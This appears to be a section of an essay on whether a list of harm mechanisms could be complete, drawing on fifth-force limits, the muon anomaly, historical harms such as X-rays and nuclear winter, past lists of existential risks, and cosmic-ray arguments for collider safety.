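A field can interact too weakly for anyone to detect its individual particles and still produce a noticeable force in bulk. Gravity does this. An undiscovered field might too, and physicists call the result a fifth force. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, compare the limits on such a force at different distances. The usual approach is to suppose that the attraction between two small masses is

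F = (Gm₁m₂/r²) × [1 + α(1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ)].

Here α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity and λ is its range. If α is 1 and λ is 0.1 millimetres, the new force adds 74% to the gravitational attraction between masses 0.1 millimetres apart, but only 0.05% at 1 millimetre. Experimenters therefore have to bring their masses very close together.

A group at the University of Washington hung a patterned platinum disc from an 83-centimetre wire above a second patterned disc, which rotated. The discs were as little as 52 micrometres apart, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper. As the lower disc turned, its gravity twisted the wire back and forth, and a fifth force would have changed the size of the twist. A thin metal membrane between the discs shielded them from electrical forces.

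| Range of the force | Strongest force still allowed | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| About a centimetre | About 1/10,000 of gravity | Murata and colleagues |
| 100 micrometres | Weaker than gravity | Carroll |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | Carroll |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism | Carroll |

A force a billion times stronger than gravity can still be weak between small objects, because the gravity between them is extraordinarily weak. Even two adults standing a metre apart attract each other with a force about equal to the weight of a fine grain of sand. At a range of one micrometre, the leftover electrical forces between molecules would be much stronger than any fifth force that the limits allow.

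Carroll's figures come from data collected in 2009, and experimenters have tightened several limits since then. Murata and colleagues consider the hypothesis that space has two extra dimensions, which would strengthen gravity at short distances. The limits known ten years ago meant that this strengthening could begin at distances of up to 23 micrometres. LHC data now limit that distance to 4 micrometres, and a tabletop experiment in China limits it to 11. In 2025 and 2026, several groups searched for new forces by comparing the light that different isotopes of calcium or ytterbium absorb. So far these searches give weaker limits than other methods, partly because physicists don't know the structure of the nuclei precisely enough.

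### The muon anomaly

For about twenty years, the best-known evidence that the Standard Model might be missing a particle came from the muon, a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and virtual particles of every kind, including any that nobody has discovered, slightly alter its strength. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes comparing the predicted and measured values as a test of the model's *completeness*. In most theories, the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive than the electron to heavy new particles.

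An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found that the muon is a stronger magnet than theorists had predicted. The gap eventually grew to about four standard deviations, according to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026). Physicists at Fermilab then repeated the measurement. They stored muons in a magnetic ring and timed how quickly the muons' spins turned relative to their direction of travel. Their final result, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, confirmed Brookhaven's.

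The change was in the prediction. Its least certain part comes from virtual quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. In 2020 theorists estimated this part from measurements of electron-positron collisions. In 2025 they switched to lattice calculations, which use a computer to solve the equations of the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) reports that the estimate rose from 6931 ± 40 to 7132 ± 61, in units of 10⁻¹¹. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) gives the remaining difference between experiment and prediction as 38 ± 63 in the same units, which is consistent with zero.

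The groups involved differ in how confident they are that this settles the matter. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues state in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) that their lattice calculation completely eliminates the tension. But the two ways of making the prediction still disagree. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues calculated a smaller part of the same effect in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026). They found a tension of 4.6 standard deviations with the collision data when a recent experiment, CMD-3, is excluded. CMD-3 conflicts with an older experiment by more than five standard deviations. Hertzog and Hoferichter add that the prediction is still about four times less precise than the measurement, so a small contribution from an unknown particle could go unnoticed. They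 also report a 5.5-standard-deviation conflict between two measurements of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The two values differ by about one part in a billion.

Even if the muon anomaly had been real, it would not have refuted Carroll's conclusion. It amounted to about two parts in a million of a quantity that physicists can measure only with very specialised equipment, and he expects that new particles with effects that small exist. An anomaly would threaten his conclusion only if explaining it required something that also acted on ordinary matter much more strongly than neutrinos do.

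### The pion and technology

Carroll writes that the last advance in fundamental physics to find a technological use was "arguably the discovery of the pion in 1947". This bears on whether future physics could give people new ways to do damage. By fundamental physics he means new particles, forces or dynamics at the level of quantum fields. Pions are short-lived particles that help to bind atomic nuclei together, and from the 1970s doctors tried treating tumours with beams of them.

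There is at least one later candidate. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang proposed that the weak nuclear force might distinguish left from right, and experimenters soon confirmed it. As Hertzog and Hoferichter explain, this asymmetry is why pions decay into muons whose spins line up, and why the positron from a decaying muon tends to show which way the muon's spin was pointing. The muon experiments depend on both effects, which other laboratories use to study magnetic fields inside superconductors and battery materials. The asymmetry counts as new dynamics on Carroll's definition, and it was proposed nine years after the pion was discovered. However, its application is a research technique that only a few large facilities can offer, so the example moves his date a little without weakening his claim much.

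The claim also depends on his definition of fundamental. Lasers and the magnetic sensors in hard disks came from discoveries in physics after 1947, but they use particles and forces that physicists already knew. His definition is the right one for a taxonomy of harm mechanisms, because a laser that blinds somebody is a combination of existing primitives.

No new particle has proved useful in nearly eighty years. Carroll expects this to continue because the particles that remain to be discovered either need enormous accelerators to produce and then decay within about 10⁻²¹ seconds, or interact so weakly that people can hardly manipulate them. Neither sort looks like a promising ingredient for a weapon. This is a better reason than the track record, which alone would be only weak evidence about the next eighty years, but it is still a judgement about which particles are left and relies on the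 same limits as the rest of his argument.

### Conditions outside the everyday regime

The everyday regime covers what a typical person experiences, and people can leave it on purpose. The LHC collides protons at a total energy 10,000 times Carroll's everyday ceiling per particle, and he makes an exception for anyone who spends time at such a machine. His argument therefore can't show that an experiment at extreme energies is safe. The usual argument for the safety of colliders is that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years. Carroll also excludes the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars, where gravity is very strong.

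Carroll's argument is therefore about as strong as evidence can be that an emergency doctor's list is complete. But a list of every way humanity could end has to include conditions that physicists or engineers might one day create, and the argument doesn't cover many of those that seem most worrying.

### The assumptions behind the framework

Step 1 rests on an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg. He held that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, if distant experiments don't affect each other's results, and if it contains things that behave like particles. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. The arguments for it work only when fields are close to their lowest-energy state.

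Donoghue gives an example of how one of these assumptions could hold only approximately. In a long row of atoms joined by springs, sound waves obey a symmetry like that of special relativity, with the speed of sound in place of the speed of light. The atoms have no such symmetry, and the waves would lose it too if the springs became slightly stiffer at large stretches. Relativity might likewise be a large-scale approximation to something quite different. That would revolutionize physics but would not by itself add an everyday harm, because physicists have tested the approximation thoroughly at everyday energies.

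Carroll also describes several loopholes. The most important for a taxonomy is that a force might depend on how particles are arranged. In an effective field theory, the field around an object is the sum of the fields of its particles. If that were false, a human brain might produce or respond to a force that a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. But the experiments above used platinum discs and colliding electrons, which are very simple arrangements, so they would probably miss a force that acted only on living tissue.

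Another possibility is that the outcomes of quantum measurements follow some subtle pattern, whereas the standard theory gives only their probabilities and treats them as otherwise random. A few theorists have explored this idea in the hope of explaining consciousness. Lastly, the world might contain non-physical causes, such as souls that act on brains.

*General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticises as an exaggeration Carroll's earlier claim that non-physical mental causes would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". It uses the example of the spin-statistics theorem, a standard result about how identical particles behave. The criticism seems fair, since one can add a cause to the world, as with ultraviolet light, without overturning every known law. But this isn't evidence that non-physical mental causes exist. Carroll says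 anyone who favours a loophole should specify how to change the Core Theory's equation, and then explain what happens to the conservation of energy.

### From known laws to a list of harms

If Carroll is right and all the loopholes are closed, we could write a very short list of harm mechanisms for everyday life: electromagnetism, gravity and the nuclear forces. The list would be exhaustive relative to the Core Theory but nearly useless, because gunshots, cyanide and smallpox would all come under electromagnetism, which is responsible for chemistry and the solidity of objects. Dickens faced the same trade-off between coverage and detail when he tried to classify existential risks. To make the list useful, we would have to work out from the laws what particular arrangements of matter do to people.

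Carroll concedes that knowing the particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics. The physicist Philip Anderson made the general point in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that require new concepts at each level of complexity.

One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips sides tens of billions of times a second, so in its stable state the molecule favours neither side. A sugar molecule is too large to flip like this, so it stays left-handed or right-handed, although the same laws hold both forms together.

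A molecule's handedness can determine whether it is harmful. One form of the drug penicillamine treats Wilson's disease, an inherited build-up of copper in the body, while its mirror image is toxic. The equations of electromagnetism do not distinguish the two forms. They affect the body differently because the body's own molecules are handed, and a physicist who knew only the equations could not tell which handedness life on Earth has.

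Calculation is a further obstacle. Physicists have had the equations for the strong nuclear force since the 1970s, but Donoghue notes that they can't solve them with pen and paper at low energies, which is why nuclear physicists rely on simpler effective theories. Calculating directly from the equations is hard even for a single muon, which is far simpler than a kidney. The disputed quark contribution makes up only about 0.006% of the quantity theorists wanted to predict, and according to Hertzog and Hoferichter, the 2025 estimate drew on 17 papers by eight independent collaborations.

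For some idealised systems, no general method can calculate certain properties, even when the rules governing the system are known exactly. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and it strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They designed rules for infinitely large grids of quantum particles, in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, so that each grid encodes a computer program. Whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program stops, so no procedure can determine for every such grid whether it has a gap.

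The theorem concerns only a family of artificial systems, and physicists can still prove that many particular materials have a gap. It also requires an infinite grid. For any finite number of particles of this kind, a computer could in principle find the energies and compare them, so the theorem doesn't imply that the effect of a poison on a human body is undecidable. Extrapolating from smaller systems to larger ones is still risky, because some of these systems seem to behave one way at every size up to an enormous threshold and then switch to the other.

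Even for small systems, a prediction that is possible in principle can be impossible to compute in practice. A full quantum description of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for some systems, but nobody has one for the whole human body, so toxicologists still have to test new compounds to find out what they do.

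## The historical record: which harms were missing from earlier lists

Applying Stanford's induction to lists of harms means asking how often people discovered a way to do damage that a careful list of the time would have omitted, and how often the discovery required new physics. Six well-known cases between 1896 and 1983 give a rough idea, and at most three of them required new physics.

### Six harms that a list of the day would have lacked

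Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months experimenters began hurting themselves and each other. In the spring of 1896 John Daniel, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, reported that a colleague's hair had fallen out three weeks after he X-rayed the man's head. Haddon's 48-hour rule would not have counted this as an injury. When burns followed, some people blamed a more familiar cause, and the inventor Nikola Tesla suspected ozone from the apparatus. Elihu Thomson, an American engineer, held his little finger close to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day to see what would happen, and after several days it swelled and blistered.

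Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898, and by 1901 Henri Becquerel had burned himself by carrying some in his waistcoat pocket. Radium poisoning was worse and took longer to recognise. Factory workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint shaped their brushes to a point with their lips, so they swallowed radium. The body stores radium in bone, as it does calcium, and the radium continues to emit radiation there. In 1925 Harrison Martland, a New Jersey pathologist, linked the workers' anaemia and decaying jaws to this process. A list of harms from 1910 could have included radium burns but missed the poisoning, which depended on both radioactivity, a recent discovery in physics, and the ordinary chemistry of bone.

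In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. A splitting nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and in 1945 bombs based on this chain reaction destroyed two cities. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, had suggested in 1934 that a heavy nucleus might break into large pieces, but physicists mostly ignored her. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of human extinction, traces the theme of scientists unleashing such power to a 1914 story by H. G. Wells. The atomic bombs in his story also used nuclear energy, but they released it through radioactive decay instead of a chain reaction and kept exploding for weeks.

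Even people who knew about fission could miss the danger. *Don't Worry*, an article from two years before the Manhattan Project, describes a French experiment with a large mass of uranium under water. The neutrons released by fission moved too fast to split many more nuclei, and the reaction died out. The physicists cautioned that the result might hold only for their arrangement, but most scientists thought it very likely held in general. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowed the neutrons with graphite and produced a self-sustaining reaction.

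Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because the gases were nonflammable and had low toxicity. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Existing models had not predicted such a large loss there because they omitted reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

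Scrapie in sheep and kuru in people puzzled researchers because the infectious agent survived treatments that destroy DNA and RNA. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that it was a protein, which he called a prion. A prion is a misfolded form of a protein the body already makes, and it causes normal copies to misfold too. This was a new principle in biology, and many biologists resisted it. But proteins fold and stick together through electromagnetism, so in physical terms a prion is a combination.

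Also in 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that the fires of a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The next year, a group that included Carl Sagan argued that the smoke could darken and cool much of the Earth, an effect now known as nuclear winter. In an interview that Dickens quotes, Ord remarks that people had talked since 1945 about how nuclear weapons might end the world but had not found this mechanism. They had suspected others, including radioactive fallout. Yet the mechanism was old. The after-effects of Mount Tambora's 1815 eruption probably inspired Lord Byron's poem "Darkness", which imagines a lifeless Earth.

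| Harm | When people recognised it | What an earlier list would have lacked | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray burns | 1896 | Damage from invisible, penetrating rays | New physical principle |
| Radium poisoning | 1925 (burns by 1901) | Energy from unstable nuclei inside the body | New physical principle, combined with known chemistry |
| The fission bomb | 1938 to 1945 | A chain reaction in uranium | New physical principle, on a generous reading |
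| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 (predicted), 1985 (observed) | A safe gas that destroys ozone at high altitude | New combination |
| Prion diseases | 1982 | A protein that spreads its own misfolding | New combination |
| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | Smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight | Known mechanism at a new scale |

### How much of this was new physics

X-rays and radioactivity clearly belong in the group that needed a new principle. X-rays are electromagnetic waves, which Maxwell's theory allowed, but nothing in the theory suggested that very short waves would damage tissue in a way that longer ones did not. Fission is a borderline case because it used neutrons, known since 1932, to release energy that physicists already knew nuclei contained. The three cases come from the same period of rapid discovery in atomic and nuclear physics, so they are closer to one event than to three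 independent ones.

The argument from new physics therefore has a real precedent. A list compiled in 1894 from the best physics available would have left out ionising radiation, however careful the compiler. But physicists in 1894 had barely explored the energies involved, and they had no theory from which they could work out the limits of their knowledge. A particle of visible light carries two or three electron volts, while an X-ray in a hospital carries tens of thousands and the particle that a radium nucleus emits carries nearly five million. If Carroll is right that physicists have now tested the Core Theory up to 10¹¹ electron volts, the precedent gives much more reason to expect surprises above that energy than at the energies found in a hospital.

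Six famous cases make a poor sample, but one can repeat the count on cases someone else chose for another purpose. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of hazards about which people had ignored early warnings. Agriculture XPRT's notice of the collection lists 14 case studies, from fish stocks, benzene and asbestos to acid rain and mad cow disease. Only medical radiation involves a process unknown to physicists in 1890. The rest involve chemistry, biology or overfishing.

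Even the philosopher John Leslie's example of a danger from "something-we-know-not-what", the Antarctic ozone hole, was an unexpected combination. It was still a good example, because it surprised everyone.

### Wells, and the scientists of 1930

Old lists are better evidence than imagined ones, because their compilers fixed the entries before anyone knew how things would turn out. In *The Extinction of Man*, an 1894 essay, Wells suggests four ways humanity might end: crabs grow huge and move onto land, man-eating octopuses come up the beaches, African ants spread unchecked, or a new disease kills everyone. In *The Discovery of the Future*, a 1902 lecture, he keeps the new animals and the disease, and adds a mass of matter from space, poison in the air from a comet or from inside the Earth, and "some drug or a wrecking madness". He is surest that the sun will cool until the Earth freezes.

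Modern lists have kept the disease and the object from space from Wells's list and dropped the crabs. His most instructive entry is the cooling sun. Physicists in 1902 thought that the sun shone by slowly contracting, which would let it last some tens of millions of years. Nuclear fusion, which Hans Bethe worked out in the late 1930s, lets it last billions, and the sun will brighten and scorch the Earth long before it fades. Unknown physics therefore made Wells wrong about the entry that the science of his day supported best, but it changed a danger he had already listed.

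In 1902, Wells mostly left out damage that people might do to themselves. Ord makes a similar point by imagining that the scientific establishment of 1930 was asked to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks it would have missed most of the risks in *The Precipice*. Nobody had yet discovered fission, engineered a gene or built an electronic computer. The idea of global warming had appeared in work from 1896, but it began to receive support only in the 1960s.

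In *The End of the World* (1930), Dennis lists comet, fire, heat, cold, drought and water as accidents that might befall the Earth. Most of these are closer to effects than to causes. One could file nuclear war under fire and nuclear winter under cold, but nobody in 1930 could have learned about either from the list. Dennis is more specific about comets, which might remove the oxygen from the air, remove the nitrogen, poison the air or set it alight. A comet might also flood the land, drag the Earth away, bombard it with boulders or stop it in its orbit so that it turned to steam. Dennis also reports the reassuring view that the worst a comet's tail could do was produce some fine sunsets. The effect that scientists now fear most from a large impact is dust and soot blocking the sunlight for months, which is not among Dennis's eight comet effects.

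Ord's scientists would have done worse than the novelists. Beard and Torres point to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler in which machines cause a catastrophe, and to *Nordenholt's Million*, a 1923 novel in which engineered bacteria destroy the food supply. Counting Wells's atomic bombs, versions of three of Ord's main risks were in print before 1930. Since people had already conceived of these risks, the scientists would have missed them largely because they had no good reason to take them seriously. They would have had no good reason to take the octopuses seriously either, and including every novelist's idea would have made the list more complete but much less useful.

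The thought experiment is also weaker evidence about physics than it may seem. Of the nine categories of risk in Ord's book, only nuclear weapons clearly depended on physics that was unknown in 1930. Computer chips rely on quantum mechanics, but physicists had already developed its basic equations by then. The other gaps in knowledge were in engineering, biology and climate science.

In the early twentieth century, people welcomed the car as a solution to streets full of horse manure. Torres (2015) argues in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* that they could not in practice have known that car exhaust would warm the planet, because climatologists had not developed the necessary theories. This seems too strong, because Svante Arrhenius had estimated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Someone carefully compiling a list of harms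 could have found Arrhenius's paper, though most experts would have advised leaving warming off the list.

### Asimov and Bostrom

Almost half a century after Dennis, the biochemist and science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote another book-length survey of the ways the world might end. *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) sorts disasters by how much they destroy. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book's five classes cover the universe, the solar system, the Earth, the human race and civilisation. These top-level classes describe effects, so a new mechanism would fit into one of them whatever its physics. The causes are listed beneath them, and the contents page has headings for asteroids, volcanoes, supernovas, new diseases, nuclear bombs, pollution and computers.

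Most of Ord's categories therefore have some counterpart in Asimov's contents. Later writers added nuclear winter, self-replicating nanotechnology and deliberately engineered pandemics. New physics also revised one of the remote natural dangers Asimov listed, as it had with Wells's sun. His chapter "The Closing of the Universe" covers the possible collapse of the universe, which came to look unlikely after astronomers found in 1998 that its expansion was speeding up.

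*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) also sorts risks by outcome, from sudden extinction to the slow loss of everything people value. All four of its classes contain an entry called "Something unforeseen". Bostrom ranks the eleven routes to sudden extinction roughly by probability and puts this entry seventh, ahead of natural disease and asteroids.

The most striking addition in Ord's 2020 list is supervolcanoes, which Bostrom had considered but left off his own list as too unlikely. Ord rates them a hundred times likelier than asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe. Scientists have found new combinations since then. In December 2024, for instance, 38 of them warned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Bostrom's entry for engineered organisms would cover such bacteria, but nobody could have learned about them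 from it.

In his version of the argument from new physics, Bostrom says that the physics disasters people have imagined, such as a particle accelerator producing a black hole, seem impossible. His main worry is that physicists discover "all sorts of weird physical phenomena" all the time, so there may be more realistic disasters that nobody has thought of. Physicists do make such discoveries, but most of the phenomena hurt nobody. Since 1938 they have discovered quarks, three kinds of neutrino, gravitational waves and several new families of superconductor, and none of these has added a new primitive to the lists made by injury researchers or students of extinction.

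### Whether the newest risks are the largest

Dickens sees a pattern in Ord's estimates. Natural risks have the lowest probabilities, existing human-made risks have higher ones, and risks from future technology have the highest. If the pattern continues, technologies that nobody has conceived of may be even more dangerous. Dickens says he is no more than 50% confident in this argument.

He describes a pattern in which more recently discovered risks look larger. Asteroids don't fit this. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord notes that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and worked out only in 1980 that they could cause mass extinctions. Scientists therefore recognised the risk of extinction by asteroid later than the risk from nuclear war, yet Ord thinks the asteroid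 risk is much smaller. The pattern fits better if one dates each risk from when it became possible, but then it describes the growing power of technology and gives no particular reason to expect new physics.

The pattern may also have arisen without any rise in danger, because people may start with high estimates for whatever they understand poorly and lower them as they learn more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts assign every new danger a probability of 1 in 20 and halve it after each decade of study. A danger studied for ten years would stand at 1 in 40, and one studied for eighty years at about 1 in 5,000. The newest dangers would then look the largest even if all of them were equally small. Ord himself alludes to this possibility when he says that asteroids might look like a very plausible way to go extinct until one considers that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without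 such a disaster.

Dickens doesn't find the reply compelling, because most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation with modern technology, and because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those near misses are good evidence about nuclear war, but they are little help in estimating the risk from a danger nobody has identified, since that estimate can be based only on the pattern itself.

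One way to test the reply is to check how risk estimates change as evidence comes in. The estimate for asteroids fell. Ord puts the chance that one at least ten kilometres across hits the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at most a hundredth of that in the next century, because astronomers have tracked the known ones. But Ord had also expected to show fairly clearly that climate change couldn't be much of an existential risk, and found this harder than he thought. The discovery of nuclear winter made nuclear war look worse. Further study doesn't reliably lower risk estimates, so inflated starting points are probably only part of the explanation.

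### Finished physics and unreal phenomena

People who claim that a list is complete have a poor record. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that scientists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of physics, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Röntgen discovered X-rays sixteen months later. Michelson did add that it was never safe to rule out further marvels, but he gave no range of conditions within which his claim should hold, and no experiment that limited what might lie outside it. Carroll gives both, so Michelson's mistake is a reason to check Carroll's argument carefully, but not to reject it.

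The astronomer Simon Newcomb made two different kinds of error. In 1888 he wrote that astronomers seemed to be fast approaching the limits of their knowledge. In 1901 he argued that a useful flying machine would require the discovery of some new metal or new force, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. In the second case, Newcomb overestimated the need for new physics because he underestimated what people could build with the physics they had. Somebody who watches only for new principles could similarly underestimate the weapons people can build with known physics.

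Scientists have also announced new physics that did not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation he called N-rays, and colleagues soon claimed to detect it coming from human nerves and muscles. The following year the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but Blondlot still reported seeing the rays.

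In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported polywater, a thick, stable form of water that condensed in fine glass tubes. In 1969 the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in a letter to *Nature* that a trace of it might kill everyone by converting all ordinary water on contact, and he called it the most dangerous material on Earth. Other chemists then found that the samples were contaminated, in some cases with a substance resembling sweat. A list of harm mechanisms compiled in 1969 and meant to be complete should still have included polywater.

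### The cases that nobody counted

The six cases in the table were selected in hindsight because they turned out to be real, so they don't show what share of proposed mechanisms are real. People would need to know that share to judge how seriously to take a new proposal. The six cases would be half of the total if scientists seriously proposed 12 new mechanisms between 1896 and 1983, but only 1% if they proposed 600. Nobody has kept a register of failures like polywater, so no one can work out the share from the historical record.

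Environmental regulators have tried to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that in most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's reports, people had warnings and failed to act. The agency acknowledges in its introduction to the second volume of *Late lessons* that the first volume left a gap by not analysing unnecessary regulation. According to Irish Environment, investigators for the second volume examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that regulators had acted against a harm that never came. BusinessGreen, in *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, reports the conclusion that scientists' early alarms over new technologies are rarely false.

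That is useful evidence about pollutants and drugs, but it doesn't supply the missing number for new physics, because the critics chose which cases to complain about and regulators had already taken those alarms seriously enough to act. Most doubtful mechanisms never lead to regulatory action. The fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, for example, went no further than a calculation.

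A review of past omissions also misses every mechanism that is still unrecognised. Miners in the Ore Mountains of central Europe were already dying of a lung disease when Georgius Agricola described it in 1556. He blamed corrosive dust, so a list of mechanisms compiled from his cases would have seemed complete. Two doctors identified the disease as cancer in 1879, and only in the twentieth century did researchers connect it with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the rock. People had been recording these deaths for more than three centuries before physicists discovered radioactivity.

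## Natural experiments that bound dangers nobody has named

If a process has happened very many times without a disaster, any disaster it could cause must be rare, even one that depends on undiscovered laws of physics. Similarly, if ten thousand heavier lorries have already crossed a bridge, a driver can be fairly confident that it will hold his, even allowing for kinds of failure that no engineer has described. Stanford's induction and the record of past omissions can only suggest that a list of mechanisms is incomplete, whereas this evidence limits how dangerous any missing mechanism could be.

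### Igniting the atmosphere

A safety argument of the opposite kind checked one named mechanism, the ignition of the atmosphere by an atomic bomb. People feared that the bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would set off fusion in the surrounding air. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. Fusion can spread only if it adds energy to the hot air faster than the air loses it. The air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent.

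The three physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every collision between them caused a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but reaching the temperatures where it was narrowest would have taken a bomb able to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air. They also considered the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the ocean.

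The report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work, as the physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood concluded that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would have taken a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain. But both studies concern fusion, so neither bears on a catastrophe that works in some other way.

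A calculation like this also does not provide a probability of disaster. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had been prepared to stop if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the 1946 analysis that could have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

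The official history of the bomb project added a different argument, that the general stability of matter in the observable universe counted against such a catastrophe. This argument involves no specific mechanism, such as the burning of nitrogen. It was too vague to be very useful in the 1940s, but physicists later made it precise for particle colliders.

### Counting collisions

Most of the concern was about two colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth. They also feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the usual up and down quarks, which could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. The third fear was vacuum decay. If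 empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a collision could start a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The strangelet fear seems to have become public by accident. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces it to a physicist who was trying to calm fears about black holes in 1999. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what a disaster would require. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and have a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. Glashow and Wilson thought most of these conditions unlikely, but wrote that repeating "unlikely" could not put such a fear to rest. So physicists looked for evidence that did not depend on theories of strange matter.

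Cosmic rays, which are mostly protons and heavier nuclei from space, provide some. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, start by asking how energetic a cosmic ray must be to match the LHC. The collider was designed to smash together protons of 7 × 10¹² electron volts each, head-on, so that all 1.4 × 10¹³ electron volts are available to make new particles. A cosmic ray usually hits a proton that is standing still, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making particles is about

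√(2mE),

where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 9.4 × 10⁸ electron volts. Setting this equal to 1.4 × 10¹³ gives an E of about 10¹⁷ electron volts.

A square centimetre of the Earth's surface receives a cosmic ray with at least that much energy roughly once every 600,000 years. The whole surface has an area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10²² have arrived since the planet formed. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over their lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. They have produced about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, and Ellis and colleagues put the total for all the stars in the visible universe at about 10³¹.

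This arithmetic does not depend on the properties of black holes or strangelets. If collisions at this energy could destroy a star by a mechanism no physicist has conceived of, even once in a billion billion collisions, the Sun would not have lasted. Ellis and colleagues note that their method would also apply to other exotic phenomena that might cause concern in future. This makes the method much more useful for a taxonomy than a longer list of collider accidents.

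### Why slow products matter

A new particle made in the LHC may move slowly because the two colliding protons have equal and opposite momentum, whereas one made by a cosmic ray keeps the ray's momentum and leaves at nearly the speed of light. If the particle does damage only when it stays inside a planet, the Earth may have survived because all the particles made by cosmic rays flew straight through.

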